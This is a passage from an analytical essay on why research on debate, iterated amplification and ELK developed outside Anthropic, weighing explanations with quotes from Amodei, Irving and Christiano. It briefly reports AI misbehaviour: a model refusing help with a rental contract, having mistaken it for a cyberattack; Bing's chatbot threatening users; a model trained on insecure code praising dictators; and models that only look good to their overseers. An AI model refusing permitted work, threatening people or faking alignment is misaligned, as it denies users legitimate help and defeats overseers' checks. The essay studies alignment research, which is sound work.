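His examples of such methods were reward modelling, interpretability and training against deliberate attacks. Debate would have been a reasonable addition to the list.

Amodei came closer to a rule for choosing projects when he compared RLHF with interpretability. Several organisations already worked on RLHF, so Anthropic did not need to persuade anyone to try it. Few people were trying to reverse-engineer whole language models, so Anthropic released its tools and about 15 hours of video lectures to help others start. The same reasoning could have led Anthropic to leave debate to DeepMind and amplification to OpenAI. But Amodei did not say so, and Anthropic worked on RLHF even though others did too.

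Anthropic also had its own idea for using AI to supervise AI, called Constitutional AI. In a conversation among the co-founders, transcribed by the website Coconote, one of them recalls it as one of the company's first big research ideas, and says it had sounded "incredibly crazy" that a written constitution would change all of a model's behaviour. Another founder replies that he and Dario had talked about it for a while. Constitutional AI is much simpler to build than debate, and in a small company it may have taken the place of debate or amplification, though this is an inference.

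### Research follows the people who lead it

If this explanation is right, each line of research should appear wherever its leader goes next and fade where nobody takes over. Debate fits well. Irving took it from OpenAI to DeepMind, then to the AI Security Institute and Resolution, and Bowman brought it to Anthropic. At OpenAI it faded after Christiano left and Barnes moved on to other work. Interpretability, which did go to Anthropic, fits too. In 2023 Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Olah "controls the interpretability agenda".

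Daniela Amodei gave a similar explanation to the Future of Life Institute. She said Anthropic had strengths in particular areas of safety research because of its size and its people's skills, and she hoped other organisations would adapt its results to their own areas.

Authorship alone does not explain the division, because Dario Amodei and Askell had both co-written early papers on debate and were both at Anthropic in 2021. Bowman presented the company's debate agenda in 2023 and traced it to the 2018 paper and to related work by Irving, Askell, Barnes and Evan Hubinger. Anthropic therefore had people with the necessary knowledge from the beginning, but the agenda came later, from researchers who made debate their main project.

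The explanation therefore has to distinguish between contributing to a paper and running the research, and it would be circular if the only sign that someone led a project were that they later continued it. But there is evidence from before the split. Barnes and colleagues name four main researchers on the debates of late 2019, none of whom helped to found Anthropic. Irving had hired Barnes. In a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano said that one of the two pieces of work he was proudest of was the theory that led him to amplification and then to its limits. But when the Amodeis listed their group's past research in the 2022 interview, they mentioned GPT-3, scaling laws, interpretability, human feedback and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and not debate or amplification.

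Amplification fits this explanation less well, because work on it continued at OpenAI under Leike after Christiano left. A team can evidently continue a line of research without the person who started it if its new manager supports the work.

The explanation also doesn't account for why the leaders went where they did. Christiano had worked with several of Anthropic's founders and could presumably have joined them.

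### The order of events

The research team was already gone when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so they could not take it with them. Other public sources are vague about when Irving left, but Christiano wrote that he ended up managing the alignment team because of Irving's departure, and he was already leading that team in May 2020. Irving therefore probably left at least seven months before OpenAI announced the split.

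ELK did not get its name until a year after the announcement, so there was no ELK project for anyone to move. But Christiano had already described the problem in his 2020 hiring post, and anyone at Anthropic could have worked on it.

The order of events is least helpful in explaining why amplification developed outside Anthropic. When Anthropic's founders were leaving OpenAI in late 2020, Reflection's book project was under way there and depended on OpenAI's models and contractors. It may have stayed because a half-finished project is hard to move, but the researchers could have left and started again.

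Christiano wrote that he would probably have moved to theoretical work earlier if Irving had stayed to manage the team. He became more willing to leave OpenAI when Anthropic's founders left, because he lost many of the people he talked to there. He also thought the upheaval made it an unusually good time to change the team's management, though he admitted this might have been a rationalisation. He called the timing "definitely not a complete coincidence", but said there were also several important coincidences.

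All this explains why the three lines of research did not leave OpenAI with Anthropic's founders, but not why Anthropic didn't start its own work on debate in 2021. The ideas were public, and Bowman's group at New York University published debate experiments in April 2022 without anyone from the original team.

### Trust that good behaviour will carry over

In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Reed asked Irving why AI companies were more optimistic about alignment than he was, and whether he and Dario Amodei had already disagreed in the same way in 2017. Irving said they had. He remembered the two of them sketching the disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI, he thought in 2018 or 2019.

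As Irving recalled, Amodei thought developers could train a model on many examples of good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to carry over. Irving expected a sharp change somewhere between human ability and superintelligence. All the training data would come from before that change, so nobody could tell in advance whether the model would "jump in the right direction".

This disagreement could explain the division. People who trust generalisation will try to improve the examples and the feedback, as Anthropic did with its first assistants, while those who distrust it will want supervision that still works when the system is more capable than its supervisor, which debate and amplification are meant to provide. People might then choose organisations according to how much they trust generalisation. Irving suggested something similar when he spoke of an "evaporative cooling"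 effect, presumably meaning that doubters leave the companies and the remaining staff become more optimistic on average.

But this is one participant's memory of a conversation seven or eight years earlier, and Irving now leads research at an organisation founded partly on the view he says he held then. He did not claim that the disagreement made him leave OpenAI or kept debate out of Anthropic. The two men also wrote the debate paper together in 2018 despite the disagreement.

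Amodei's statements give only partial support. He told the Future of Life Institute that he expected lessons from aligning current AI systems to carry over better than speculation about future ones, even if future systems had very different designs. But this is a claim about what researchers can learn, and he could believe it without trusting a model's good behaviour to last. In the same interview he warned against assuming that the future would resemble the past. In his example, a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got them right 70 or 80% of the time, even though the models' general ability to predict text had improved smoothly. He thought something similar might happen as models approached human level, which is close to the sudden change Irving worries about.

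By 2023 Amodei openly doubted that alignment would generalise. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that current methods worked for today's tasks, but that a more powerful model, or the same model in a different situation, might not stay aligned. He didn't think models were either aligned or doomed by default. He thought the result might depend on details that developers did not understand, and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened its users. His proposed remedy was interpretability, which developers could use to look inside the model for problems that ordinary tests had missed. He compared alignment methods to a training set and interpretability to a test set, and said this would work only if developers never trained the model to look good under that inspection.

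If Irving's memory is accurate, Amodei had either changed his mind by 2023 or always held a more qualified view. Either way, the two now share much of the doubt and differ mainly in what they do about it. Amodei wants to inspect the models, while Irving wants supervision he can show to be reliable, ideally with a proof.

Christiano confirms that the issue divided researchers at the time. Asked in 2021 what they disagreed about most, he first named whether AI systems would learn to do what their trainers wanted or only to look good to them, in a way that would "generalize scarily" to new situations. He also listed how alien the systems' knowledge would be and how much time people would have to adapt. He added that more experimentally minded researchers tended to be more optimistic about questions such as what people can verify and how alien that knowledge will be. Anthropic's founders described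 themselves as experimentally minded, so the remark fits them, but Christiano did not name anyone.

The evidence on who was right is mixed. Irving described a study in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators, but he cited OpenAI research in which training on good behaviour improved a model more widely. Reed objected that better models should generalise better. Irving thought that was probably true, but said nobody should rely on it as much as the companies do. Claude Fable had just refused to help him with his rental contract, apparently because it mistook his question for a cyberattack.

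Trust in generalisation also doesn't distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic. OpenAI continued to work on amplification, but its Superalignment team later made generalisation from weak supervision one of its main subjects.

### Theory and companies that build models

Christiano gave clearer reasons for his choice than anyone else did for theirs. He told TIME that he had written his doctorate on learning theory and that theoretical research was his natural strength. He had spent four years on experiments at OpenAI largely because experimental work on alignment was undeveloped and he could help get it started. Wanting to return to theory was "definitely the biggest thing" in his decision to leave. He had also thought a little about policy, because he expected that AI companies would need outside pressure and that it would help to have people who were not seen as partisans of a company.

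These reasons explain why he did not follow his former colleagues to Anthropic. He wanted to do theory and to speak independently about policy. Anthropic, like OpenAI, was a company that built large models, so he had little reason to move from one to the other. If he had left OpenAI mainly because his colleagues had gone, he could have joined them.

Christiano did not think theory was the only work worth doing. In the same 2021 session he still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to apply alignment methods to the most advanced models, and he gave two reasons for wanting strong teams of that kind at companies:

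- Alignment might turn out to be only moderately hard, and people might still fail because they did a poor job under pressure. Teams with practice would do better.
- If alignment needed big new ideas, those teams would have to test the ideas and put them to use.

The second reason made ARC depend on the companies, because Christiano hoped to find an algorithm they could adopt. In his announcement of ARC, he said he also expected to implement and study techniques that came out of the theory. He was proposing a division of labour between two kinds of organisation and showed no sign of a quarrel with either company.

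Irving thinks the companies neglect theory out of habit, because experiments have served them well. He told 80,000 Hours that they were once rather dismissive of theory about alignment, and that they now say they want to do it but still don't, for "various cultural and historical reasons". He conceded that they might be right to rely on experiments, but he wanted the field to try both.

Amodei argued for experiments on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that coming up with a method is easy and only "a very small fraction of what needs to be done". In his view, researchers who try a method on real models discover ten new ideas and ten new ways for it to go wrong. He thought people who were certain that Constitutional AI could never work for powerful systems were overconfident, because the way to find out what works is to try things.

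The history of debate gives this argument some support, since experiments revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments before anyone wrote down the theory. But those experiments used human debaters, and a company intent on training its newest model might not have run them. Later theoretical work showed how general the problem was and which kinds of argument avoid it.

The need for a separate organization explains ELK well, but companies have done theoretical work on debate and amplification. OpenAI's researchers worked out the complexity theory in the 2018 debate paper, and Irving and his colleagues wrote *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* at DeepMind. After the split, OpenAI's work on amplification was mostly experiments on language models, which Anthropic could have run equally well.

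### Models too weak to debate

The closest thing to a founder's explanation comes from the 2023 interview. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why safety research needed the most advanced models, Amodei gave debate and amplification as examples. He said that in 2018 he and his co-authors thought human feedback would not be quite enough and that these two methods would take them further. But attempts at debate had been "really limited by the quality of the model". Two models have to argue coherently enough for a person to judge them, and on some topics that might take a better model than any that existed in 2023.

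Amodei was defending Anthropic's decision to build large models, not explaining how it chose its first projects, but his remark suggests a possible explanation. A new company had to train its own language models before it could do much with them. In the meantime it could study small ones, and Anthropic's first interpretability paper looked at models with only one or two layers. Amodei added that in about 2020 he had not expected interpretability to depend so much on powerful models, so he would have had reason to think that a company without them could start with interpretability.

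Later experience also fits the explanation that models were too weak. Anthropic's first attempts at multi-round debates broke down, and in 2026 Irving still saw models fail after a few turns. But weak models cannot explain why Anthropic ran no debates between people. Askell had helped to propose such debates, OpenAI had already run them, and they needed no AI. Models were also strong enough for amplification. OpenAI's book project succeeded with GPT-3, which several of Anthropic's founders had helped to build, and Anthropic had large models of its own by the end of 2021. ARC didn't need a model for ELK because it worked on the problem mostly on paper.

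Models were also at much the same stage everywhere. Their limits can explain why nobody had AI systems debating well in 2021, but not why DeepMind responded by preparing for debate while Anthropic worked on other things.

The table sets each explanation against the three lines of research.

| Explanation | Debate | Iterated amplification | ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research follows its leaders | Strong. Irving took it to DeepMind, and Bowman brought it to Anthropic | Partial. It continued at OpenAI after Christiano left, under Leike | Strong. Christiano developed it at the organisation he founded |
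| Order of events | Strong for the split itself, since Irving had already gone. Weak for Anthropic's choices in 2021 | Weak. The work was under way at OpenAI when the founders left | Strong for the name, weaker for the problem, which Christiano had described in 2020 |
| Trust in generalisation | Possible, but it rests on Irving's memory, and Amodei's later statements only partly fit | Weak. OpenAI kept amplification and also studied generalisation | Possible. Christiano called generalisation a main disagreement, but did not give it as a reason for leaving |
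| Theory needs a separate home | Weak. OpenAI and DeepMind both did theory on debate | Weak. The later work was mostly experimental | Strong. Christiano gave theory as his main reason for leaving |
| Models too weak | Partial. It covers debates between AI systems, but not between people | Weak. GPT-3 was good enough for the book project | None. The work needed no models |
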